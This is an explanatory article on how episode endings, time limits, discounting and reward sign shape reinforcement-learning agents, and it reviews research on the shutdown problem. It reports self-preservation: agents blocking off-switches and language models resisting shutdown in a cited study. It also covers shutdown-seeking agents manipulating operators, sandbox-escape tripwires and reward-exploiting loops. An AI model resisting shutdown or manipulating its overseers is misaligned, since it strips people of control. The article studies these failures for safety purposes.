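# How episode endings and time limits act as hidden rewards in reinforcement learning

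## What an episode is and the three ways it ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation, and after each action it receives a number that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total of these numbers. It usually proceeds in episodes. In each one, the agent starts somewhere and acts for a while, then the episode ends and the environment resets for another attempt. The agent receives no more reward from an episode after it ends, so the rule that ends it determines which rewards the agent can still collect. In practice, this rule acts much like a reward, because changing it can change the best behaviour in a task even when the reward function stays the same.

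### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A charging dock lies beyond cell 5, and an open stairwell lies beyond cell 1. The *state* is the part of the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just the robot's cell. On each step the robot takes one of two *actions*, left or right, and receives a *reward* of 10 if the step brings it into the dock and 0 otherwise, even if it enters the stairwell. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "always go right".

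Rewards usually count for less the later they come. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay, and the *return* from time t is the sum of what follows:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 3 and always goes right collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy. For this robot, the values are 10 in cell 5, 9 in cell 4, 8.1 in cell 3, down to about 6.6 in cell 1.

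The agent has to learn these values from experience. It could wait for each episode to finish and add up the rewards. Many algorithms instead make an update after every step, moving the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward from that step and V(s′) is the current estimate for the state the agent reached. Using an existing estimate in place of the rewards the agent has not yet seen is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, the robot repeatedly walks from cell 3 to the dock, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target (real algorithms move it part of the way). On the first walk only cell 5 changes, to 10. On the second walk the target for cell 4 is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the third the target for cell 3 is 8.1. The effect of the dock spreads back one cell per walk. No rewards follow the dock,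 so the target for the final step is the reward alone.

### Failure, success and the clock

The robot's episode can end in failure at the stairwell or in success at the dock. A robot that paces back and forth in the middle reaches neither, so the designer will probably add a time limit of, say, 100 steps.

*Frozen Lake*, a standard practice task in the Farama Foundation's widely used open-source library Gymnasium, has all three endings. A player crosses a slippery four-by-four grid of ice, and the episode ends when the player falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has made 100 moves. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, while falling into a hole gives 0, the same as moving onto safe ice. Holes are bad only because they end the episode before the player can reach the goal, as with the stairwell in the corridor.

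*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) sorts endings into two classes. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and typically means that it has succeeded or failed at the task. Truncation happens when time runs out, although the episode could have continued. The Farama Foundation, the organisation behind the Gymnasium library, distinguishes the two slightly differently, by whether the cause of the ending lies inside the task. By that definition, an episode may also be truncated when a robot leaves its test area, even without a time limit, if the boundary is only a physical restriction of the set-up.

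The Farama wording seems more useful because some time limits belong to the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks in which the agent should do as well as possible within a fixed period from tasks in which the limit is used only during training, to give the agent more varied experience. If the robot's job is to reach the dock within 100 steps, running out of time is a termination, and the remaining time has to be part of the state. If the limit only keeps the episode from running indefinitely, reaching it is a truncation. A termination is therefore an ending that belongs to the task, after which no more reward can come, while a truncation is imposed from outside on a task that could have continued.

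Finite-horizon tasks end after a fixed number of steps, while indefinite-horizon tasks end eventually but at no set time. Continuing tasks, such as controlling some industrial processes, never end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a chatbot conversation as an example of a variable-length episode, since its length depends on the chatbot's decisions and the user's responses.

Gymnasium reports termination and truncation to the learning algorithm as separate signals, and newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) follow the same design. The termination signal enters the learning target directly:

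r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 if the step ended the episode by termination and 0 otherwise. At a truncation the estimate of future reward stays in the target. An algorithm that confuses the two deletes it, which is a common error.

The choice between termination and truncation can change which behaviour is most rewarding, even when the reward function stays the same. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car that crosses it at full speed and on course for a wall loses nothing, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the value estimate at the line includes the coming crash, so the agent learns to drive more safely towards the end and gives up some reward within the race.

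### Why zero is a choice

Leaving V(s′) out of the target is the same as setting it to zero. The usual way to formalize this is with an *absorbing state*. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an imagined state that the agent enters after the last step, where every action leads back to the same state and gives a reward of zero. The robot's rewards become 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and so on for ever. The sum stays the same, so one definition of return, an infinite sum, covers both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

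Assigning zero after termination is harmless when adding up rewards, but it can cause problems when an agent can choose between ending the episode and continuing. Algorithms commonly use zero on the grounds that it is uninformative. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that zero is uninformative only if the rewards average zero, which they seldom do.

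A variant of the corridor makes the point. Remove the dock's reward, and let the robot receive a constant reward c on every step that it stays in the corridor. Staying for ever is worth

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

which with γ = 0.9 comes to 10 if c is 1 and to −10 if c is −1. Stepping into the stairwell is worth 0 in both cases. The same fall therefore costs the robot 10 in one version and saves it 10 in the other, although nobody touched the stairwell or its reward. (Whether rewards run positive or negative thus has a large effect on whether agents learn to prolong episodes or cut them short.) More generally, if ending now pays R and the best way of carrying on is worth C, an agent that maximises its return will end the episode whenever R is greater than C. A designer who never thought about R has still set it, to zero.

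*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) shows that the terminal state's value of zero is relative to the other rewards. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant b from every reward lowers every value by b/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the loss depends on how many steps remain, which varies with the policy, so the ranking can change. The paper restores the original ranking by giving the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ), which is equivalent to also subtracting b from every imagined reward after the end.

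*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from preferences between possible histories of an agent and asks when a reward function can represent them. Its main theorem gives five conditions under which one can, with the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened, set to zero. The rewards are then unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward preserves the preferences, but adding 1 to every reward changes them because longer histories gain more than shorter ones.

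### Terminal rewards as endless payments

A designer who dislikes the implicit zero can attach a reward R to the final step. This is equivalent to an absorbing state that pays a steady (1 − γ)R per step from that moment on, because

(1 − γ)R × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − γ)R × 1/(1 − γ) = R

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for reaching the dock is worth the same as gaining 1 per step forever. A penalty of 10 for the stairwell is worth the same as lying at the bottom and losing 1 per step forever. If walking loses 2 per step and the dock is locked, walking forever is worth −20, so the stairwell is the better option at −10.

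The per-step equivalent of a terminal reward depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, a one-time penalty of 10 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 on every step forever. If a designer raises γ to make an agent more far-sighted but leaves the terminal rewards unchanged, those rewards become smaller relative to what the agent could earn by continuing. At γ = 1 there is no per-step equivalent, because any constant nonzero reward adds up to an infinite total.

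The reward needed in the absorbing state depends on when its rewards start. Kostrikov and colleagues start them one step after the final reward, so their return at the last step is r + γrₐ/(1 − γ), where rₐ is the absorbing state's reward per step. To match a one-off reward of 10 at γ = 0.9, rₐ must then be about 1.11 instead of 1. The formula is exact on paper, but they found training much less stable when they used it directly than when the algorithm learned the absorbing state's value recursively, as it does for any other state.

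### Endings as discounts

Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook uses the absorbing state to put episodic and continuing tasks into one notation. Formally, the agent stays in this imagined state for ever, although in reality it goes back to the start and tries again. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) removes the imagined state and moves the ending into the discount factor, γ, which depends on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The return multiplies each reward by all the discounts on the way to it, so a transition with γ = 0 cancels all later rewards. In the corridor, the step right from cell 5 would give a reward of 10, have a discount of 0 and put the robot directly back in cell 3. Every other step within the corridor would keep its discount of 0.9. The separate episodes would then form one continuous walk with the same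 returns as before.

The zero belongs to a transition rather than a state. If the designer attached it to cell 3 because new episodes begin there, an ordinary step left from cell 4 would also count as an ending and wrongly cut off the robot's future rewards.

White uses a simulated taxi, which has to collect a passenger and deliver them elsewhere on a grid, to show how serious this kind of mistake can be. Each step has a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turns carry a small extra penalty. When White attached the zero discount to being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi picked up the passenger but never delivered them. It drove out of the cell and back in indefinitely, because each re-entry cut off all later penalties. That loop had a return of −2.6, which was higher than the return from driving to the destination.

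Setting the discount to 0 at the pickup stopped the looping but left a smaller fault. The taxi took the route to the passenger with the highest reward, regardless of which way it would face afterwards, and finished with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, it found the best route, which had a total reward of −7.7.

A discount between 0 and 1 is thus a partial ending, and it can also be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues. If an episode ends with probability β on some transition, a discount of 1 − β gives the same expected return. A constant discount of 0.9 therefore gives the same expected return as no discounting and a one-in-ten chance that the episode ends after each step.

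## How the sign of the reward makes an agent seek or avoid the end

In a task that can end, adding the same constant to every reward can produce an agent that never finishes, or one that fails on purpose as fast as it can.

### What a constant does to the return

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the designer adds c to the reward on each of them. The return rises by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

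or by cT if there is no discounting. If no policy can end the episode, every return rises by the same c/(1 − γ), and the policies keep their order. Otherwise the rise depends on T. A positive c adds more to long episodes than to short ones, and a negative c takes more away from them. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, an episode of 3 steps gains 2.71, one of 20 steps gains 8.78 and an endless one gains 10.

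In the corridor, a robot that walks from cell 3 to the dock has a return of 8.1, while one that paces forever has a return of 0. Adding 1 to every reward raises the return to 10.81 for docking and 10 for pacing, so the robot still docks. Adding 2 instead raises the returns to 13.52 and 20, so the best policy is to pace forever. Pacing becomes better than docking when the added reward exceeds about 1.11, whichever cell the robot starts from.

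The switch follows from the earlier rule that ending is best when its reward, R, exceeds the value of continuing, C. Adding c to every reward raises R by c, because ending takes one step, but raises C by c for every remaining step, discounted, up to a total of c/(1 − γ). If ending gives no reward, R is zero, so the agent avoids the end when C is positive and seeks it when C is negative.

### A goal and a pit

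Suppose an agent stands one move from a pit and n moves from a goal. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −5 for falling into the pit, and both end the episode. Each move, including the last, adds a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Walking to the goal returns 10 − n, and jumping into the pit returns −5 − 1 = −6. The two returns are equal when the goal is 16 moves away, and jumping into the pit returns more when the goal is farther than that. If the reward per move is −2, the returns are 10 − 2n and −7, so jumping into the pit returns more when the goal is at least nine moves away.

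| Reward per move | Pit | Goal 5 moves away | Goal 10 moves away | Goal 20 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| −2 | −7 | 0 | −10 | −30 |

In general, with a cost of k per move, the pit wins when n is greater than 1 + 15/k, where 15 is the gap between the two terminal rewards. (A designer could widen the gap with a harsher penalty for the pit, but the size of failure penalties raises problems of its own.)

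Designers usually add a step cost to make an agent hurry, and this works over short distances, but an agent early in training does not know the short route. If it wanders for 40 moves on average before it finds a goal only 5 moves away, continuing is worth about −30 under its current policy, much worse than the −6 for entering the pit. An agent that first learns to prefer the pit may stop exploring before it learns the way to the goal.

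Now suppose each move gives a reward of 1 instead, with γ = 0.99. An episode that never ends is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent right next to the goal would get only 11 for stepping into it, 1 for the move plus 10 for the goal, so it never does. The goal reward would have to exceed 99 to change this. The choice also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, never ending is worth only 10, so the same agent goes straight to the goal.

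### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved a version of this result for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but it is useful for proving theorems.

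AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the agent will observe next. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a *semimeasure*. If a hypothesis gives one observation a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others zero, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret that 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies on this step, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions.

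Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. Any environment with missing probability can be converted into a second one by assigning that probability to a special "death" observation, which then repeats forever with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof splits the expected return into rewards before death, which are equally likely in both environments, and rewards after death, which are all zero. An agent like AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though its designers never specified that reward.

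The next two theorems concern a simpler agent that already knows the true environment. For this agent, an action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. Theorem 7 assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that at least one available action has a value other than 0. That value must then be positive, so the agent will not choose certain death. Theorem 8 assumes that all rewards are negative. Every action that leaves some chance of survival then has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. A designer who shifts the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

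These theorems cover cases where death is certain and all rewards have the same sign. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where death is only a risk. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the agent dies before receiving it. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

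Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards reverses this. The safe policy is now worth 0.4, and the risky one is worth 1.4/3, or about 0.47. The agent now accepts a 50% chance of death on every step, even though both rewards are still positive.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never learn from its own death. Each dangerous step it survives is evidence that the step was safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of dying, along the path it takes, tends to zero regardless of the true risk. Agents in ordinary training don't have this problem, because their episodes end repeatedly and the learning algorithm updates its estimates each time.

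Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should count as death. It is missing because some hypotheses stop making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to happen where the agent is likely to die. They suggest treating it as ignorance, so that the missing 0.1 could belong to any possible future. A pessimistic agent would then value each policy by assuming the worst of those futures.

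If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst future is one of endless zeros, and the ignorance reading gives the same values as the death reading. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst future is a reward of −1 at every step, so an action that leads only to missing probability is as bad as anything that could happen, and the agent has no reason to seek it. In the example with the risky action, where the lowest possible reward is 1, the ignorance reading raises the risky policy's value from 2/3 to 4/3, which is higher than the safe policy's.

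Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Still, their alternative suggests that the death-seeking theorem follows from one way of interpreting a gap in the agent's beliefs, rather than from intelligence in general. Ordinary episodic training has no such gap, because the learning algorithm explicitly sets the value after termination to zero.

### Avoiding the end without a reward for survival

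An agent may avoid endings even if nobody rewards it for staying alive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments on curiosity-driven agents, which seek out what is new to them. These agents learned to avoid dying in games even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become familiar. They compare the value of continuing with the value of starting again, rather than with zero.

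*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a more general reason to expect avoidance. It keeps the rules of Pac-Man but replaces the score with other reward functions. For most of these functions, policies that maximise the long-run average reward tend to avoid dying immediately, because death is a single state that leads only to itself, while a surviving agent can settle in many other states. If rewards were assigned at random to ten states where an agent could stay for ever, one of them death, then death would be the best only one time in ten.

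Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply similar reasoning to trained agents in unfamiliar situations. They start with a reward function that makes shutting down optimal, then swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is close enough to 1, shutting down is no longer optimal. The more such states there are, the more reward functions favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

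Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because agents generalise from what they have learned. An agent that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because its training included no albino snakes. This seems a strong objection to using the result as a forecast. Counting reward functions is also a poor guide to any particular one a designer has chosen. White's taxi, for example, which was penalised at every step, found a way to end its own task again and again.

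### When the agent can influence its own off-switch

The same comparison between R and C applies if the episode ends when a shutdown button is pressed, and the agent can press or block the button. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. The agent has no reason to interfere only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally.

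Thornley also proves that more patient agents will give up more reward to manipulate the shutdown button. For an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, avoiding an immediate shutdown is worth up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and up to 100 at γ = 0.99.

One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that this leaves out the request to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also object to disobeying it. But Thornley argues that a reliable aversion to tampering is difficult to train. They disagree largely about how well training can instil respect for human wishes, which the theorem does not address.

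There is some experimental evidence that language models avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models had been told to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt, so the study shows little about whether they valued running for its own sake.

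### Agents that seek shutdown

One proposed solution is to make an agent seek its own shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a fuller proposal, in which the agent's only final goal is to be shut down and its designers put obstacles in the way. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer to unlock it once the agent has done enough useful work.

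As a rough illustration, suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 100, γ is 0.99 and there are no other rewards. Doing the work leads to shutdown on step 20, for a discounted return of about 83. Breaking into the safe would take until step 50, for a return of about 61, so the agent works. If it learns to hack and can open the safe by step 5, the return from breaking in rises to about 96. The agent then shuts itself down, and the designers lose it but learn that it had a dangerous skill.

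Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in making shutdown the agent's goal. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could train for it by giving a large reward whenever the agent presses its shutdown button. The agent also can't overdo this goal, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips, by contrast, might keep counting them, or make more in case it had miscounted.

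The most familiar objection is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. In the illustration, annoying its operators into pressing the button by step 10 would be worth about 91 to the agent, more than the 83 it would get for working. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a design fault that developers can discover safely and fix. For instance, developers could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, first cutting the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. In the illustration, a delay of more than 10 steps would make working the better choice again. This reply is reasonable if the agent's misbehaviour is merely annoying, but less reassuring if the quickest way to alarm the operators is to do serious harm.

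The agent must also be useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that shuts down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but does little work. The obstacles to shutdown have to be hard enough to keep it working, yet easy enough that an agent with any dangerous ability will overcome them.

Conitzer's version of the proposal is meant to meet both requirements by placing one sandbox, or closed computing environment, inside another, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any worrying ability should give the agent a quick way out of the inner sandbox. To catch an agent that gains unrestricted web access, for example, the designers could set up a public web page that lets the agent out as soon as anyone visits. Conitzer lists several ways this could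 fail. The designers might overlook a dangerous ability, or people might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would defeat the purpose of making it weak. Society might also come to depend on an agent that eventually reaches the button.

Training could also instil the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure. An agent that seeks shutdown may start to treat useful steps towards it as rewarding in themselves. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps, as an agent with a positive step reward does, even though its designers wanted it to seek shutdown.

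### Agents that are neutral about length

Another approach is to train an agent to have no preference about when its episode ends. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. Such an agent may prefer earning more money to less over 100 steps, but it has no preference between any 100-step trajectory and any 200-step one, however good or bad either is. Having no preference means that the agent chooses at random when offered the two. Balancing the rewards so that ending and continuing are worth exactly the same would not reliably produce this behaviour, because any small change in either reward would make the agent prefer one.

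Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent will collect 4 coins if its life is short and 10 if it is long, and the two are equally likely. It could pay 1 coin to tamper with its off-switch and make a long life 90% likely. An ordinary agent tampers because this raises its expected total from 7 coins to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. The neutral agent ignores the change in probability. Tampering would leave it with 3 coins instead of 4 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

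Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function designed to produce this neutrality in simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier attempts. For a coin of value c, attempt number i pays

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of its chosen length, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long episode. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short episode and 4 in a long one, collecting it gives c/m = 1 either way. The factor with λ discourages repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, after two long episodes the reward for a third is multiplied by 0.9, while the reward for a short one is multiplied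 by about 1.11. The agent can't remember what it chose before, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same episode length and 1 means an even split between two lengths. Conventionally trained agents scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64–67% for the conventionally trained agents. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept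 the new agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on choices between definite outcomes. It then tested whether they would accept a lower score at every given length to make a later shutdown more likely, which raised the expected score. Before training, Qwen's average probability of accepting was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. This is encouraging, because the models had not trained on choices of this kind. However, Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than the intended one. The tests were also written multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not predict what it would do as an agent facing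 a real shutdown.

Neutrality has a drawback, since a longer episode is often better for the user too. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent chooses between episode lengths at random, no matter how many extra coins it could collect by staying on. In a grid with 2 coins available in a short episode and 4 in a long one, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time and a neutral one averages 3. If the long episode offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 51. With two lengths, a neutral agent always averages at least half of the best possible total, but with ten lengths its average could fall to about a tenth of it.

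Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley answers that neutral agents can still be useful in the wider world, where they would act much like ordinary agents that were certain they could not affect when they were shut down. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

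## Ending on failure

When a walking robot falls over and its episode ends, it loses every reward it could still have collected. This loss works as a penalty even if the fall itself has a reward of zero. If continuing from the next state would be worth V, ending the episode there reduces the robot's return by γV. With V = 100 and γ = 0.99, adding a failure penalty of 5 makes the effective penalty 104.

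### The forgone reward

In *Cart-Pole*, a standard practice task, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual version, where each step with the pole upright gives a reward of 1 and dropping the pole ends the episode. There is no explicit penalty for dropping the pole, but an agent that drops a pole it could have balanced forever loses 9 in discounted future reward at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

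An *alive bonus* is a fixed positive reward for every step that an episode continues. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a bonus of 1 per step is enough on its own for an agent to get a high score in the Atari game Breakout, where keeping the ball in play also breaks more bricks.

The standard versions of several simulated walking robots also include an alive bonus. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed the bonus from three of them before testing a method for preventing falls, because it already implicitly encoded the safety goal.

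Without an alive bonus, the reward forgone by falling can be negative, in which case falling is a gain, like jumping into the pit in the earlier example. If a robot that has not learned to walk loses 0.5 per step for the energy it uses, an alive bonus of 0.6 per step makes falling a loss again.

The bonus can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose standing still earns a bonus of 1 per step, while walking earns 2 but carries some risk of falling on each step. At γ = 0.99, standing is worth 100. Walking with a 2% risk per step is worth 2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 67, so standing still is better. Walking is better only when the risk is below about 1%. At γ = 0.9, a fall forfeits less discounted future reward, so walking is better at any risk below about 11%.

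### How large a failure penalty must be

The forgone reward may be too small to prevent failure, or have the wrong sign, so designers often add an explicit penalty P. How large P must be depends heavily on the time between the decisive mistake and the failure. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The driver may go on collecting rewards for speed until the collision.

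Suppose that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a fatal choice leads to failure H steps later whatever the agent does in between. At best, the doomed agent collects r_max on each of those H steps and then receives the penalty, for a return of

r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − γᴴP

An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min on every step for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe choice is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second, which requires

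P > [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − r_min] / [γᴴ(1 − γ)]

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty P must exceed about 10.6 if failure takes 10 steps, 173 if it takes 100 and 646 if it takes 200. A longer delay lets the agent collect more rewards before it fails. It also reduces the penalty's effect on the fatal choice, because the agent discounts the penalty by γᴴ when it makes that choice.

Adding a constant c to every reward lowers the required penalty by c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an alive bonus of 0.11 lowers it by 11. When failure takes 10 steps, the required penalty is 10.6 without the bonus, so the bonus makes an explicit penalty unnecessary. Subtracting 1 from every reward instead raises the required penalty to 110.6.

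The effect of the discount factor depends on the sign of the rewards. These are the required penalties when failure takes 10 steps:

| γ | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 110.6 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 1,010 |

At γ = 0.5 the agent barely takes account of anything 10 steps away, so only a huge penalty deters it from a failure that distant. Raising γ solves this problem, but if the agent's rewards are negative, it also increases the future negative reward that the agent would avoid by failing.

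Thomas and colleagues derive the same threshold in a different form. In their version, a failed agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and loses C on every step, where

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Dividing C by 1 − γ converts it to a one-off penalty and gives exactly the bound on P above. The algorithm sets the value of an unsafe state to −C/(1 − γ), where an ordinary algorithm would use zero. The designer only has to specify which states count as failures, such as a robot lying on the ground. The algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to look 10 steps ahead and updates C as it observes higher or lower rewards. On four simulated robots, it matched or outperformed several other safety methods with far fewer failures.

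*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result. If failure always follows a fatal choice within some fixed time, then above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and is also the best of the safe policies. Under the same worst-case assumptions, the paper's threshold is exactly r_max higher, because it allows for one more reward on the step where the agent fails. In the two examples above, this threshold is about 11.6 and 174.

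Their formula can also give a much lower threshold, because it replaces the worst imaginable safe future with the worst one the agent would face if it acted optimally. If every state from which the agent can still avoid failure is worth at least 5, the threshold for a 10-step delay drops from 11.6 to about 6.1. If every such state is worth at least 11, losing that value is enough to deter the agent from failing without an explicit penalty.

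Massiani and colleagues illustrate how the choice of rewards affects the threshold with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero was enough. They then gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right distance, regardless of its speed. This also rewarded satellites moving too fast to save, and the required penalty rose to 111. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raised it to 136, because safe satellites now lost reward too, and failing would end those losses.

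Since delay is so expensive, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. If a designer can recognise a doomed robot 90 steps before it hits the ground, the penalty in the earlier example falls from 173 to 10.6. (Ending the episode at that point has other uses in training, which a later section covers.)

A penalty for failure works poorly when the designer will accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, a safe one and a rewarding one that leads to failure. The designer would accept the rewarding action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies are equally good, so training could settle on any of them.

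Both guarantees also assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state. When outcomes are partly random, even careful behaviour may carry some risk. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action has a probability below p of ever leading to failure, while an unsafe action has a probability of at least q of leading to failure within H steps. Their bound requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, but they also note that q cannot exceed p, so the extension does not yet provide a usable number. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the resulting behaviour worse when no policy can rule out failure.

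### What a larger penalty costs

A penalty far above the threshold can keep an agent from learning a task, because the agent will incur it often while it is still learning. In theory the penalty does no harm, since an optimal agent never incurs it. Suppose a robot can stand still for a return of 0 or try to jump a gap, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of P for falling in. If P = 10.6, jumping is worthwhile once the robot succeeds more than about 51% of the time, but if P = 173, it has to succeed about 95% of the time. A robot that has learned to stand still gets no more practice at jumping, so it may never reach that level.

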